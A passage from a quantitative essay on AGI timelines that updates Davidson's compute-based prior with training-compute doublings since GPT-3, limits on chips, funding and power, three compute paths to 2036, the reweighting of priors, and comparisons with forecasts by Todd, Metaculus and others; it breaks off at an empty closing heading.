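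Raising spending from $4.6 million to $1 billion takes 7.8 doublings, and the fall in price adds 6.6, for a total of 14.4 by 2036. The next 64 years bring another 25.6, all from cheaper compute. The chances of AGI by 2036 and by 2100 are then

14.4/(90.8 + 58.7 + 14.4) = 8.8%

40.0/(90.8 + 58.7 + 40.0) = 21%

The calendar-year prior gives 4.2% by 2036 and 80/443, or 18%, by 2100. The two priors give nearly the same probability for the century as a whole but different probabilities for its early decades.

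| Period in which AGI arrives | Compute prior | Calendar-year prior |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2036 | 8.8% | 4.2% |
| 2037 to 2050 | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| 2051 to 2075 | 4.9% | 5.5% |
| 2076 to 2100 | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| Total by 2100 | 21% | 18% |

The years to 2036 make up a fifth of the period to 2100, but they hold 42% of its probability under the compute prior, compared with 23% under the calendar-year prior. The compute prior adds 4.6 percentage points to the probability of AGI by 2036. Only 1.5 of those points come from the years between 2037 and 2100, and the other three or so come from the possibility that AGI arrives after 2100 or never.

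The yearly chance shows where the difference arises.

| Year | Doublings per year | Compute prior | Calendar-year prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.90 | 0.60% | 0.27% |
| 2036 | 0.90 | 0.55% | 0.26% |
| 2037 | 0.40 | 0.24% | 0.26% |
| 2050 | 0.40 | 0.24% | 0.25% |
| 2100 | 0.40 | 0.21% | 0.23% |

Until 2036, the compute prior's yearly chance of AGI is about twice the calendar-year prior's. When spending stops growing, that chance falls by more than half, to slightly below the calendar-year prior's. Compute prices contribute almost nothing to this drop, because they halve every 2.4 years before 2036 (a hundredfold fall in sixteen years) and every 2.5 years afterwards. Each year after 2036 still supplies about 1.3 times as much effort as a calendar-year trial. But by then the compute prior has counted the equivalent of 241 failed calendar-year trials, compared with 80 for the calendar-year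 prior, and the extra failures outweigh the faster pace.

In practice, spending would probably level off over several years, which would turn the sharp drop between 2036 and 2037 into a gradual decline. Letting spending grow with the economy would hardly change the later figures, because growth of 2% a year adds only 0.03 doublings a year.

On this path, compute grows by 0.90 doublings a year, slightly below the historical average, so acceleration contributes nothing. Conversion raises the forecasts but does little to concentrate them in the early decades. If compute kept growing at 0.92 doublings a year until 2100, the chance of AGI would be 8.9% by 2036 and 33% by 2100, so only 27% of the century's probability would fall by 2036. Most of the increase in that share, from 23% to 42%, comes from the slowdown that Davidson assumes after 2036.

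The share of the century's probability that falls before 2036 hardly depends on the chance of success per doubling. With X at 1, the compute prior gives 16% by 2036 and 34% by 2100, a share of 46%. With X at 10, it gives 5.7% and 14%, a share of 40%. On this path, the share stays between 36% and 49% for any value of M, compared with 20% to 36% for the calendar-year prior. Using half a virtual success lowers the central forecasts to 6.3% and 15% but leaves the share at 42%.

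A forecaster who distrusts every estimate of X can therefore still draw a conclusion about timing. If compute is the right measure of attempts at AGI, and its growth slows by more than half after 2036, at least a third of the century's chance of AGI falls by 2036. Davidson's combined forecast, which also gives weight to calendar years and researcher-years, puts a similar share of the chance before 2036, with 8% by then and 20% by 2100. It also assumes that growth in the number of researchers slows from 11% a year to 4%.

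### The argument that AGI comes soon or much later

Several writers have used the same reasoning to reach much bolder conclusions. Carl Shulman, a researcher who had reviewed a draft of Davidson's work, made one such argument in a June 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that the compute used for AI systems had grown by more than 20 orders of magnitude since 1952, and perhaps by 24. A little more than half of that growth came before 2010, and the rest came in only thirteen years. Shulman concluded that the yearly chance of AGI was "very elevated", because developers were passing through the possible compute requirements for AGI about four times as fast as they had for most of the field's history.

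Shulman's prior is roughly uniform over orders of magnitude of compute between two limits. At the low end, it seemed very unlikely that AGI would need no more computation than a fruit fly's brain performs in a minute. At the high end, developers should be able to beat brute-force evolution, since they don't have to try the same fatal mutation a billion times, for example, or discard most of what a network has learned in each generation. Shulman expected the current growth in compute to cover about half of the remaining orders of magnitude in the next ten years or so. A uniform prior then puts about half the probability of AGI in those years, assuming that people build it at all.

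Davidson's formula gives a far lower probability than Shulman's figure. With M at 91, reaching a 50% chance of AGI would take another 150 doublings of compute from the 2020 level, or 45 orders of magnitude. The difference comes mainly from Shulman's upper limit, which makes each doubling a sizeable part of the remaining range. Davidson's log-uniform distribution also allows for an upper limit, and it gives 19% by 2036 and 53% by 2100 on the $1 billion path. Shulman's figure is higher because Shulman expected faster growth and a lower limit. Shulman also cited the rapid advances of language models as support, so the figure was not purely a prior.

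An upper limit on the compute needed for AGI supports "soon" better than it supports "much later". Under the log-uniform distribution, the yearly chance of AGI rises from 1.2% in 2021 to 1.5% in 2036, then falls to 0.7% when spending stops growing. It recovers to 1.1% by 2100 as failures rule out more of the range. Under Davidson's main formula, the chance doesn't recover this way. So if AGI doesn't arrive during the spending boom, whether a forecaster should expect a long wait depends partly on their confidence in the upper limit.

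Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He had once thought it a mistake to put so much probability on the 2020s, because doing so seemed to treat our own time as special. He changed his mind after deciding that the uncertainty should be spread over orders of magnitude of effective compute instead of years. Effective compute counts savings from better algorithms as extra hardware. Aschenbrenner expected it to grow by more than ten orders of magnitude in the 2020s, whereas Moore's law (the long-running trend towards cheaper computing) had supplied only 1 to 1.5 per decade even at its best.

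Aschenbrenner argued that much of that growth can happen only once. Developers can go from spending a million dollars on a model to building computing clusters worth $100 billion or even $1 trillion, but after that, spending can grow only about as fast as the economy. Chip designers can specialise hardware for AI and switch to less precise arithmetic, but these gains also run out. Algorithms should improve more slowly once most of the available scientific talent works on them, although Aschenbrenner considered this the least certain part of the forecast.

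Aschenbrenner concluded that the most likely single year for AGI is late in this decade, but he accepted that people could reasonably disagree about the median date. Knowing when the yearly chance peaks is no reason to think the peak is high, so the most likely year can be very far from the median. On Davidson's $1 billion path, every year up to 2036 is more likely to bring AGI than any later year, yet there is a 91% chance that AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2036. If the later trend in prices could somehow continue indefinitely, the chance that AGI has arrived wouldn't reach 50% until the 2370s.

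Dwarkesh Patel wrote of AGI in a June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, "It's either this decade or bust," adding that "bust" meant a lower probability per year. Training compute had been growing more than fourfold a year, and Patel thought chips, power and the size of the economy would prevent that growth from continuing beyond 2030. Progress would then have to come mostly from algorithms, where researchers would already have found the easier improvements.

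Benjamin Todd gives a more detailed version in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published by the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours in March 2025 and updated in October 2026. Todd argues that AGI is more likely in the next five years than in the five after that, though people commonly assume the two are about equally likely. The total compute for AI is tripling each year, but limits on making chips could cut its growth to about 50% a year from 2029. The number of researchers can't keep doubling every one to three years for long either. If both slow dramatically, Todd estimates, two years' worth of progress would take five to seven years. If the yearly chance of AGI is proportional to the pace of progress, it would then fall to between 29% and 40% of its earlier level. The drop in Davidson's path is similar, to 44%.

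Todd's rough probabilities, however, imply a gentler decline in the yearly chance. Todd gives 40% to a fast scenario in which transformative AI arrives within a few years, 30% to a medium one in which it arrives by about 2036, and 30% to everything else. If the fast scenario ends with 2029, its 40% works out at about 14% a year. The medium scenario's 30% is half of the remaining 60%, or about 11% a year over six years. On these numbers, the yearly chance falls by only about a quarter in the early 2030s, and any collapse comes later. Todd cautions that the percentages can move by 25 points from day to day.

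The argument's weakest assumption is that the slowdown will come. As 80,000 Hours points out, companies earning trillions of dollars from AI could afford to overcome some of the limits on chips and power. AI systems might also take over much of the research. One of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress accelerates sharply, made this point in a reply to Patel's essay. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a human by 2032. The reply put the date at the end of 2028, because AI systems that program better than any human would speed up the search for better algorithms. The compute prior omits this effect because it counts only hardware. If the reply is right, the yearly chance of AGI could keep rising after the growth of compute slows.

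Another objection is that AI systems may lack something other than compute. Patel doubted that AGI was close mainly because language models don't build up experience the way an employee does. Ryan Greenblatt, another of the Dwarkesh Podcast commenters, put the compute of a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about what GPT-3 used. An AI system that learned as efficiently as the best humans, with the same amount of computation, would therefore need no more hardware than developers already have. In that case developers would lack a method, and they might discover it before compute doubles again. More compute would still help, because researchers could run more experiments, but the yearly chance of AGI would depend less on the growth of compute than the formula implies.

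AI systems may also need things that extra compute can't speed up. Todd raises the possibility that they can't learn many important jobs without years of data from real workplaces. Todd thinks most such obstacles look surmountable but could delay AGI until the late 2030s, when the compute prior's yearly chance has already fallen. The prior dates each success to the year the compute record was broken, without allowing for the time people need to learn what a larger system can do. On Davidson's path, a five-year delay of this kind would keep the yearly chance high until 2041.

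## How many doublings have happened since 2020, and what does the prior say now?

In 2021 Davidson expected the compute used in the largest training run to double 11 to 21 times between 2020 and 2036. About 13 of those doublings seem to have happened already, though the number is uncertain because the leading laboratories have mostly stopped saying how much compute they use.

### The largest runs since GPT-3

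Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold (*Trends in AI* dashboard, updated November 2026). Fivefold growth is one doubling every 5.2 months. But this trend is among the five largest models, and the compute prior counts only new records. The next table lists some of the largest runs and the doublings since GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

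| System | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Doublings since GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | 6.1 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 7.4 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | above 10²⁶ | more than 8.4 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10.7 |

Grok 4 is the largest training run Epoch AI names, but it came out seventeen months ago and is unlikely to still be the largest. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed models are limited after early 2025, so a larger run could easily be missing from Epoch's data.

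Data centre sizes give a rough idea of what developers could have done since. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do around 70 runs the size of GPT-4 in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took. A single run using all of that capacity would take about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. By the end of May 2026, the largest site in Epoch AI's data was Meta's Prometheus, with computing power equivalent to 760,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It would perform 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP if it ran for 90 days at 40% of peak speed. Extending the fivefold trend from Grok 4 gives about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026.

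A reasonable estimate for the largest training run so far is therefore 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 12.7 doublings above GPT-3. The plausible range is from 10.7 doublings, if no run has used more compute than Grok 4, to 14. Adding 12.7 to the 58.7 doublings between 1956 and 2020 gives a total of 71.4.

### Spending beat the forecast

Davidson's low case for 2036 assumed that the price of compute would fall a hundredfold and that the largest training run would cost $100 million, which would buy about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 used slightly less compute than that. At the recent pace of growth, the largest run would have reached that amount within another two months, so it probably passed the low case in late 2025 or early 2026, about ten years early.

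GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, shows that the forecast was wrong about spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Even the lowest values give a cost of $130 million, so spending had passed Davidson's low figure for 2036 by the autumn of 2024. Values near the middle of each range give a cost of about $390 million and, if the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP of compute.

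On those middle values, GPT-4.5 used nearly 900 times as much compute as GPT-3. Spending rose 85-fold, or 6.4 doublings, and a dollar bought ten times as many operations, another 3.4 doublings. Davidson's low case had 4.4 doublings from spending and 6.6 from cheaper compute over the sixteen years to 2036. Spending had already gone well past its sixteen-year total, while cheaper compute had reached only about half of its own, even though prices fell about twice as fast as Davidson assumed.

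The cautious case failed here, and Davidson had called it conservative at the time. If spending had kept growing at its 2012 to 2018 pace, it would have reached $100 million by 2023. Cotra's earlier model and a fuller one that Davidson published in 2023 did better. According to Astral Codex Ten, both came fairly close on spending and the price of compute.

Cost estimates have become patchy too. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest runs had grown by a factor of two to three a year for eight years, and projected that it would exceed $1 billion by 2027. Epoch AI's dashboard now gives a factor of 3.5 a year. But Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the costliest run in Epoch AI's database and shows only a tenfold rise between GPT-4 and July 2026, to hundreds of millions of dollars, or about one doubling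 a year. The most likely reason for the gap is that the database has no cost estimates for the newest and most expensive runs. A run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP would have cost about $1.3 billion in 2026, if the amount of compute a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since OpenAI trained GPT-4.5.

### What the count misses

The simplest problem is that some compute figures are missing. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, took 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, but it labels the estimate speculative. Epoch AI got the number by scaling up a guess about an earlier Claude model. The plausible range spans a factor of four, or two doublings.

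Developers once spent nearly all of a model's training compute on pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. They now add long periods of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Epoch AI includes pre-training in a model's total but records fine-tuning separately if the developer describes it that way or if it is clearly a distinct phase, so the total can leave out a large reinforcement learning phase. When one model generates synthetic data to train another, the compute used to generate it doesn't normally appear in the second model's total either.

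These omissions have little effect on the prior. If reinforcement learning doubled the compute of the largest run, the count would rise from 71.4 to 72.4, a small change in a sum that already includes a median of 91. Even a tenfold error would add only 3.3 doublings.

Experiments are harder to leave out of the count. When Lee wrote, the Atlanta site could have trained 23 models the size of GPT-4 every month. By Davidson's definition, none would have been an attempt at AGI, because none would have broken the record. Final training runs are also now a small part of laboratories' spending. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. A $1.3 billion run would be less than 3% of that. The rest pays for experiments, smaller models and answering users' requests.

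Davidson assumes that the largest training run grows in proportion to all the compute that researchers use, and OpenAI's recent growth gives this some support. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power rose from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, doubling about twice a year. The largest run has also doubled about twice a year since 2020. OpenAI's total includes compute used to serve customers, so this is a loose check, but it gives no sign that the count of doublings is far too low.

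The count of doublings can also stay flat while AI improves. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer, reports that GPT-4.5 disappointed and that companies were no longer gaining enough from larger pre-training runs to keep advancing quickly. Yet on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models trained to reason at length, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. A prior that counts only the compute of the largest run misses this kind of improvement, except for any extra compute it required.

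### What could slow the growth

According to Epoch AI, longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, but runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods. On current trends, the largest runs will reach that limit around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. If nothing replaced the growth from longer runs, compute would grow about 2.9-fold a year instead of fivefold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

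Chip production is growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

The leading laboratories can outpace chip production for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Anthropic and OpenAI together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's simplified example, two companies that start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year, while the world total triples, double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. After that, they can't grow faster than the total. They must also split their chips between training and serving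 customers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports estimates that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply it is growing only three- to fourfold. The price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, whereas the prior assumes that prices fall steadily.

Funding may limit the growth of compute before chip supply does. Investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, about 3% of US economic output. Once laboratories can no longer take a larger share of the available compute, quadrupling their compute every year would require this investment to more than double annually, even with better chips. Doubling each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of today's US economy. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. Financing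 is already tighter. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that investment by five large technology companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Laboratories' spending on compute is still growing quickly, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the increase at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

Electricity looks like a weaker limit, at least in the United States. The largest data centres are approaching a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, but Astral Codex Ten's *Links For February 2026* (2026) relays Epoch AI's argument that the country can produce enough power to keep scaling. Developers also need permission to build at each site. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so a developer forced by local opposition to start again elsewhere can lose much of that time. The largest run needs only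 one or a few big sites, so opposition would have to occur in many places at once to slow it.

Data centres take so long to build that most of the sites that will matter in early 2028 are already public. The largest data centre today, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta plans to reach 3.7 million at its Hyperion site by January 2028. That would be 1.3 doublings in about fourteen months, or one about every eleven months, whereas the record doubled every seven months between August 2024 and mid-2026. Growth in training compute need not slow as much, because developers can train one model across several sites, but these plans suggest that the recent pace is already hard to maintain.

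### Three paths to 2036

The three paths below all start from 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2026. They are illustrations chosen to cover the limits above, not forecasts by Epoch AI or Davidson.

On the slow path, the compute used in the largest run doubles in 2027 and again in 2028 as sites now under construction open. Investors then refuse to spend more on each run, and compute grows only because chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, the historical rate according to Epoch AI.

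The middle path assumes that training runs stop getting longer, so growth in compute slows to 2.9-fold a year until 2030. The largest run of 2030 would use about 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, close to the 2 × 10²⁹ that Epoch AI has said will probably be feasible by then, as quoted in Longterm Wiki's *AI Timelines*. From 2031, compute grows by 50% a year, the rate Todd suggested for a world short of chips.

On the fast path, compute keeps growing fivefold a year until 2030 and then doubles every year. The largest training run in 2030 would be six times the size that Epoch AI considered feasible.

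| Path | Doublings, 2027 to 2030 | Doublings, 2031 to 2036 | Largest run in 2036 (FLOP) | Approximate cost of that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2.8 | 2.3 | 6.5 × 10²⁸ | $3 billion |
| Middle | 6.2 | 3.5 | 1.7 × 10³⁰ | $20 billion to $80 billion |
| Fast | 9.3 | 6.0 | 8 × 10³¹ | $1 trillion to $4 trillion |

The cost ranges depend on whether chips improve by 49% a year, as they have since 2023, or by 30%. Davidson's high case for 2036 was $100 billion of spending and about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The fast path reaches that much compute in 2030 and the middle path in 2034, while the slow path ends at a tenth of it.

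The chance of AGI by the end of 2036, given none by the end of 2026, again comes from m/(M + n + m). With M at 91 and n at 71.4, the three paths give

slow: 5.0/(91 + 71.4 + 5.0) = 3.0%

middle: 9.7/(91 + 71.4 + 9.7) = 5.6%

fast: 15.3/(91 + 71.4 + 15.3) = 8.6%

Counting calendar years gives a probability of 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or 2.6%, for the same decade. On the slow path, counting compute instead makes almost no difference. On the middle path, it doubles the probability, about two-thirds of which falls before the end of 2030.

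The fast path is somewhat awkward as a forecast. Nobody could spend trillions of dollars on one training run unless AI had already transformed the economy, and it would perhaps be strange for that to happen without AGI. As with Davidson's $100 billion case, the spending itself would be evidence that AGI was close, and the formula doesn't include that evidence.

Uncertainty about the size of the largest run so far matters only if the size of future runs doesn't depend on it. If compute grows from today's level at the middle path's rates, the forecast stays between 5.6% and 5.7% whether the largest run so far used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP or 5 × 10²⁷. But if limits on chips and money fix the 2036 run at 1.7 × 10³⁰ FLOP, a smaller run today leaves more doublings to come, so the forecast is 6.8% for the smaller figure and 4.9% for the larger. The exchange rate between research and compute, X, has a bigger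 effect. On the middle path, the forecast is 9.8% when X is 1 and 3.7% when X is 10.

### Why so much growth changed so little

Davidson's graph assumed that spending would reach $1 billion by 2036, which meant 14.4 doublings in sixteen years. Had compute followed that path, there would have been 5.4 doublings by the end of 2026 and 9.0 still to come. The forecast for the next ten years would now be

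9.0/(91 + 58.7 + 5.4 + 9.0) = 5.5%

This is almost the same as the middle path's 5.6%, even though compute has doubled more than twice as many times as it would have on that path.

None of the 12.7 doublings since 2020 produced AGI, so they now count as failures, which lowers the chance that the next doubling succeeds from 0.66% to 0.61%. Without those failures, the middle path would give a 6.1% chance of AGI instead of 5.6%. The reduction is small because the failures were unsurprising. Even someone who had known in 2021 how fast compute would grow would have put the chance of AGI by the end of 2026 at only 12.7/(91 + 58.7 + 12.7), or 7.8%.

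Faster growth also means more trials each year. At the recent average of about two doublings a year, the yearly chance of AGI was around 1.4%, more than double what Davidson's $1 billion path implied. If growth continues at fivefold a year, the yearly chance stays near 1.4% until 2030. On the middle path, it is 0.9% in 2027 and drops to about 0.35% in 2031. Only future doublings count as new trials, so the forecast won't rise unless fast growth continues. On the middle path, the extra doublings before the slowdown just offset the extra failures and the slower growth of the 2030s.

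### The middle path with a late start

A forecaster who accepts the late start, on the grounds that no system below 10²¹ FLOP could have become AGI, has a much shorter record. From there to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP is 20.9 doublings, and 12.7 of them have happened since GPT-3. With M still at 91, the middle path gives

9.7/(91 + 20.9 + 9.7) = 8.0%

With the evolution version's median of 66.4 doublings, the result is 10.0%.

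The recent failures affect the forecast more here because they make up most of the record. Leaving them out would raise the evolution version's forecast from 10.0% to 11.5%, compared with a rise of half a percentage point for the 1956 start. They have the largest effect when a late start is combined with a median equal to the compute of one human lifetime, a combination Davidson declined to use. The largest run has now used about 2,000 lifetimes' worth of compute, and the failures since 2020 lower this combination's forecast from 35% to 24%.

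## How much weight should the compute prior get?

Davidson averages the forecasts that come from counting years, researcher-years and compute. Each prior needs a weight, and the weights have to change as the years pass without AGI.

### Why failure changes the weights

Davidson explains the reason with the example of a red button. A coin toss has secretly set the button so that each press has either an 80% or a 1% chance of making a popping sound. Before the first press, the chance of a pop is the average of the two, 40.5%. A silent first press is evidence for the 1% setting, because silence is more likely under that setting. By Bayes's rule, the probability of the 80% setting falls from 50% to 17%, and the chance of a pop on the next press falls to 14%.

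Davidson at first thought updating the weights was optional, but concluded that keeping them fixed leads to contradictory beliefs. Suppose the button's chance of making a sound on each press is set to either 50% or 0%, and the two settings are equally likely. The chance that it ever makes a sound can't exceed 50%, because half the probability is on the 0% setting. But if the weights stay fixed, each press has a 25% chance of making a sound, even after many silent presses, so the chance of a sound within three presses is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. Anyone who accepted bets at both sets of odds would be certain to lose money.

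For AGI, the silent press is the lack of success by 2020. With one virtual success, each prior gave that outcome a probability of M/(M + n). This is 299/363, or 82%, for the calendar-year prior, and 90.8/(90.8 + 58.7), or 61%, for the compute prior with X at 5. If the two began with equal weights, the compute prior's weight is now

0.607/(0.607 + 0.824) = 42%

Davidson has 43%, which matches the slightly lower count of failures behind the published tables.

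The next table pairs the calendar-year prior with each of four versions of the compute prior, with equal starting weights in every pair. The last two columns give Davidson's forecasts for each pair, assuming $100 billion of spending on the largest system in 2036.

| Version of the compute prior | Chance it gave to no AGI by 2020 | Its weight after 2020 | Its weight after 2026 | AGI by 2036, fixed weights | AGI by 2036, updated weights |
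|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 5 | 61% | 42% | 41% | 8.4% | 7.8% |
| X = 1 | 24% | 22% | 20% | 13% | 8.3% |
| Lifetime | 51% | 38% | 36% | 10% | 8.6% |
| Evolution (late start) | 89% | 52% | 48% | 13% | 14% |

Updating the weights makes the forecast much less sensitive to X. With fixed weights, lowering X from 5 to 1 raises the forecast by more than half, but with updated weights the increase is only half a percentage point. The more optimistic version assigned a probability of about 76% to AGI arriving by 2020, so it lost most of its weight when AGI didn't arrive by then.

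The late start protects the evolution version from this penalty, because it had only 8.2 doublings of failure by 2020. Counting those doublings gives it a weight of 52%. Davidson reports that its weight rises to 55%, which would be correct only if it had no failures. Since 2020, another 12.7 doublings have failed, and the evolution version now has slightly less weight than the calendar-year prior.

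### The mixture behind the 8%

Davidson's central estimate starts with 30% on each of the three priors and 10% on the possibility that AGI is impossible. The last figure is small because most experts regard AGI as feasible in principle and the human brain shows that general intelligence can exist. The 10% also covers the view that AGI needs so many separate achievements that a century of effort would have almost no chance of producing it. This hypothesis gains weight every year that AGI doesn't arrive, because its absence is certain if AGI is impossible and less than certain under the three priors.

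Half of the compute prior's 30% weight goes to the evolution version. The reconstruction below uses X = 5 for the other half and assumes $1 billion of spending in 2036.

| Hypothesis | Starting weight | Weight after 2020 | AGI by 2036 | Contribution to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar-year prior | 30% | 32% | 4.2% | 1.4 points |
| Researcher-year prior | 30% | 26% | 8.0% | 2.0 points |
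| Compute prior, 1956 start | 15% | 12% | 8.8% | 1.0 point |
| Compute prior, evolution version | 15% | 17% | 16% | 2.8 points |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 13% | 0% | 0 points |

The total is 7.2%, close to the 7.5% in Davidson's detailed results, which the headline rounds to 8%. Updating the weights barely matters here, since fixed weights would give 7.4%. The compute prior has less than a third of the weight but accounts for more than half of the forecast, and the evolution version alone accounts for nearly two-fifths. A reader who rejects the late start therefore rejects the largest single part of the 8%.

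The low estimate of 1% combines a first-trial probability of 1/1000 with no weight on compute and 20% on AGI being impossible. The high estimate of 18% uses 1/100, puts 40% on compute and 40% on researcher-years, and gives 80% of the weight to late starts. Davidson considers both quite extreme, because each combines several independent choices that all push in the same direction. Even the high estimate reaches only 35% by 2100.

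Davidson says that the weights come from intuition. The main reason to favour the compute prior is that it uses more information about the effort going into AI, but it also needs more speculative assumptions, such as a value for X or an estimate of the computation in evolution, which is the main reason against it. Davidson finds these reasons about equally persuasive and so weights the priors equally.

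The recluse in the thought experiment cannot settle the matter, but someone who has followed AI since 2012 has more evidence. Progress was fastest when compute grew fastest, and few people would say AGI was as likely to arrive in 1975 as in 2025. This supports counting inputs instead of years. It gives less support for choosing compute over researcher-years, because the number of researchers was also growing quickly.

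This choice has a modest effect on the forecast. With 10% kept on impossibility, splitting the rest between calendar years and researcher-years would give a forecast of 5.1%. Putting the rest on compute instead, still split equally between its two versions, would give 11.5%.

Bringing the mixture up to date lowers its probability of AGI. The same starting weights now give a 4.4% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, assuming compute follows the middle path from 2027 to 2036 and researcher-years keep growing at 11% a year. The weight on the compute prior has fallen to 27%, and the weight on impossibility has risen to 14%.

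### Evidence that the prior ignores

In 2021, the state of actual AI systems was a reason to lower the forecast. They were far from able to run a company, write a novel or conduct scientific research, and Davidson thought they weren't improving fast enough to get there within a few years. How far to lower the forecast depends on the size of the gap, the speed of progress, how steady that progress is likely to be, and how well anyone can judge all three.

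The simplest correction is to assume that AGI won't arrive before a certain date and count the years until then as failures. Assuming no AGI by 2025 cut Davidson's estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. Most of the fall comes from removing five of the sixteen years in which AGI could have arrived. The assumption proved right, but this kind of correction can only lower a forecast, so it doesn't help a forecaster who looks at AI systems and finds them closer to AGI than expected.

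Davidson also discusses evidence that might raise the estimate. Expert surveys and Cotra's report gave higher probabilities of AGI in the coming decades. Economic history is mixed evidence. American income per person has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, which is a reason to doubt that anything as disruptive as AGI is near. But several models fitted to much longer records of world output predict that growth will accelerate this century.

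A direct measure of progress towards AGI would make the prior much less useful. The number of transistors on a chip, for example, has risen steadily enough to extrapolate, so there is no need to forecast it by counting failed attempts to reach a target. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind for AGI in 2025. It divides human cognition into ten areas and uses adapted psychological tests to score AI systems on each. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, describes the measure. GPT-4 scored 27% of the level of a well-educated adult and GPT-5 scored 57%.

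Those models came out 29 months apart, so a straight line through their scores would reach 100% in early 2029. But nobody knows whether the last points are as easy to gain as the earlier ones. The scores were very uneven, with serious weaknesses in long-term memory, and such a weakness could keep a system from doing most jobs while lowering its score by only a few points.

### Forecasts that take AI systems into account

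Now, people who look at AI systems themselves give far higher probabilities than the prior does. Todd's rough figures, updated in October 2026, give a 70% chance of transformative AI by about 2036. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was about 2033 in early 2026. A model from Epoch AI, which uses trends in neural network performance to set an upper limit on the compute transformative AI could need, gave the same date.

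Sarma and colleagues also describe how far leading AI figures disagree. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted in January 2026 that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award in computer science, said in October 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. LeCun argues that language models can't reach human-level AI because they lack a model of the world and can't plan.

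These forecasts concern different events. Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the economy and society, so it could arrive before or after AGI in Davidson's sense. Metaculus uses a definition of AGI that is easier to meet than many others. Amodei's prediction covers several fields, whereas Davidson's AGI has to perform virtually all cognitive tasks.

Definitions can shift a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Machines that could do every task would make full automation possible, so much of the 69-year gap reflects how people respond to the wording.

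Even so, differences in definition can't explain most of the gap between these forecasts and the prior. The next table compares two of the forecasts with the compute prior over the same period, using the middle path and an X of 5. The last column divides the forecast's odds by the prior's.

| Forecaster | Period | Forecast | Compute prior | Growth in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Todd | By the end of 2036 | 70% | 5.6% | 39 times |
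| Metaculus | By the end of 2033 | 50% | 4.6% | 21 times |

The Metaculus figure overstates the disagreement, because a prior for an easier goal should start higher. Todd's figure may too, since AI could transform the economy before it can do everything people can.

One reason to discount such forecasts is that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI. Another, which Sarma and colleagues note, is that the companies investing the most in AI often make the boldest claims about when it will arrive. Past experts also tended to say AGI was 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were asked. But that habit can't explain forecasts of one or two years, which could be proved wrong very soon.

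### How strong the evidence has to be

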